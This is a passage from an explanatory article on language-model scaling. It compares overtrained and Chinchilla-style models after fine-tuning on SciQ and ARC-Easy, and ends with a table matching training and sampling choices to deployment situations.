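| SciQ | 1.2% against 0.22% | 56.1% against 29.0% | 66.8% against 57.6% |
| ARC-Easy | 0.14% against 0.07% | 5.6% against 1.5% | 8.2% against 3.4% |

The overtrained models still perform better in every comparison, although the best amount of overtraining is somewhat lower after fine-tuning. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions with supporting passages, the best model before fine-tuning had 37 million parameters and was trained on 3,100 tokens per parameter. After fine-tuning, the best model had 149 million parameters and 190 tokens per parameter, or 84 million parameters and 600 tokens per parameter with answers only. Roberts and colleagues consider this consistent with overtrained models being harder to fine-tune.

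They tested each model only on the task they had just taught it, so their scores would miss much of the harm that Springer and colleagues describe. A model could forget other abilities without scoring lower. They also used a single low learning rate, 0.00002, which tends to limit forgetting.

*EvoLM* (2025) cites an earlier scaling law in which the gains from fine-tuning depend more on model size than on the amount of pre-training data. If the model will be fine-tuned, this may favour stopping a larger model early over training a small one for a very long time.

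### Which option suits which situation

| Situation | Suitable option | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The size is settled, the run is far past 20 tokens per parameter, and the model will serve few answers that are easy to check | Stop early and draw more samples | Use grows past the break-even volume |
| The size is open, and many users will each want one answer | Train a smaller model for longer, as Sardana and colleagues recommend | Demand falls short of the forecast |
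| The size is open, and every question will get several samples and a reliable check | Train a much smaller model for much longer and sample it, as Roberts and colleagues recommend | Nobody has tested this above a billion parameters |
| The model will serve far fewer tokens than it trains on, with one answer each | Follow the Chinchilla rule | Later use makes a large model expensive to serve |
| Suitable text is scarce | Train a larger model on the text available | Every answer takes more compute |
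| Heavy fine-tuning or 4-bit compression will follow | Avoid thousands of tokens per parameter, and compare checkpoints after the change | The best base model may not give the best final one |
| Nobody can check the answers | Finish the run and serve one answer, or a vote | Extra samples add little |
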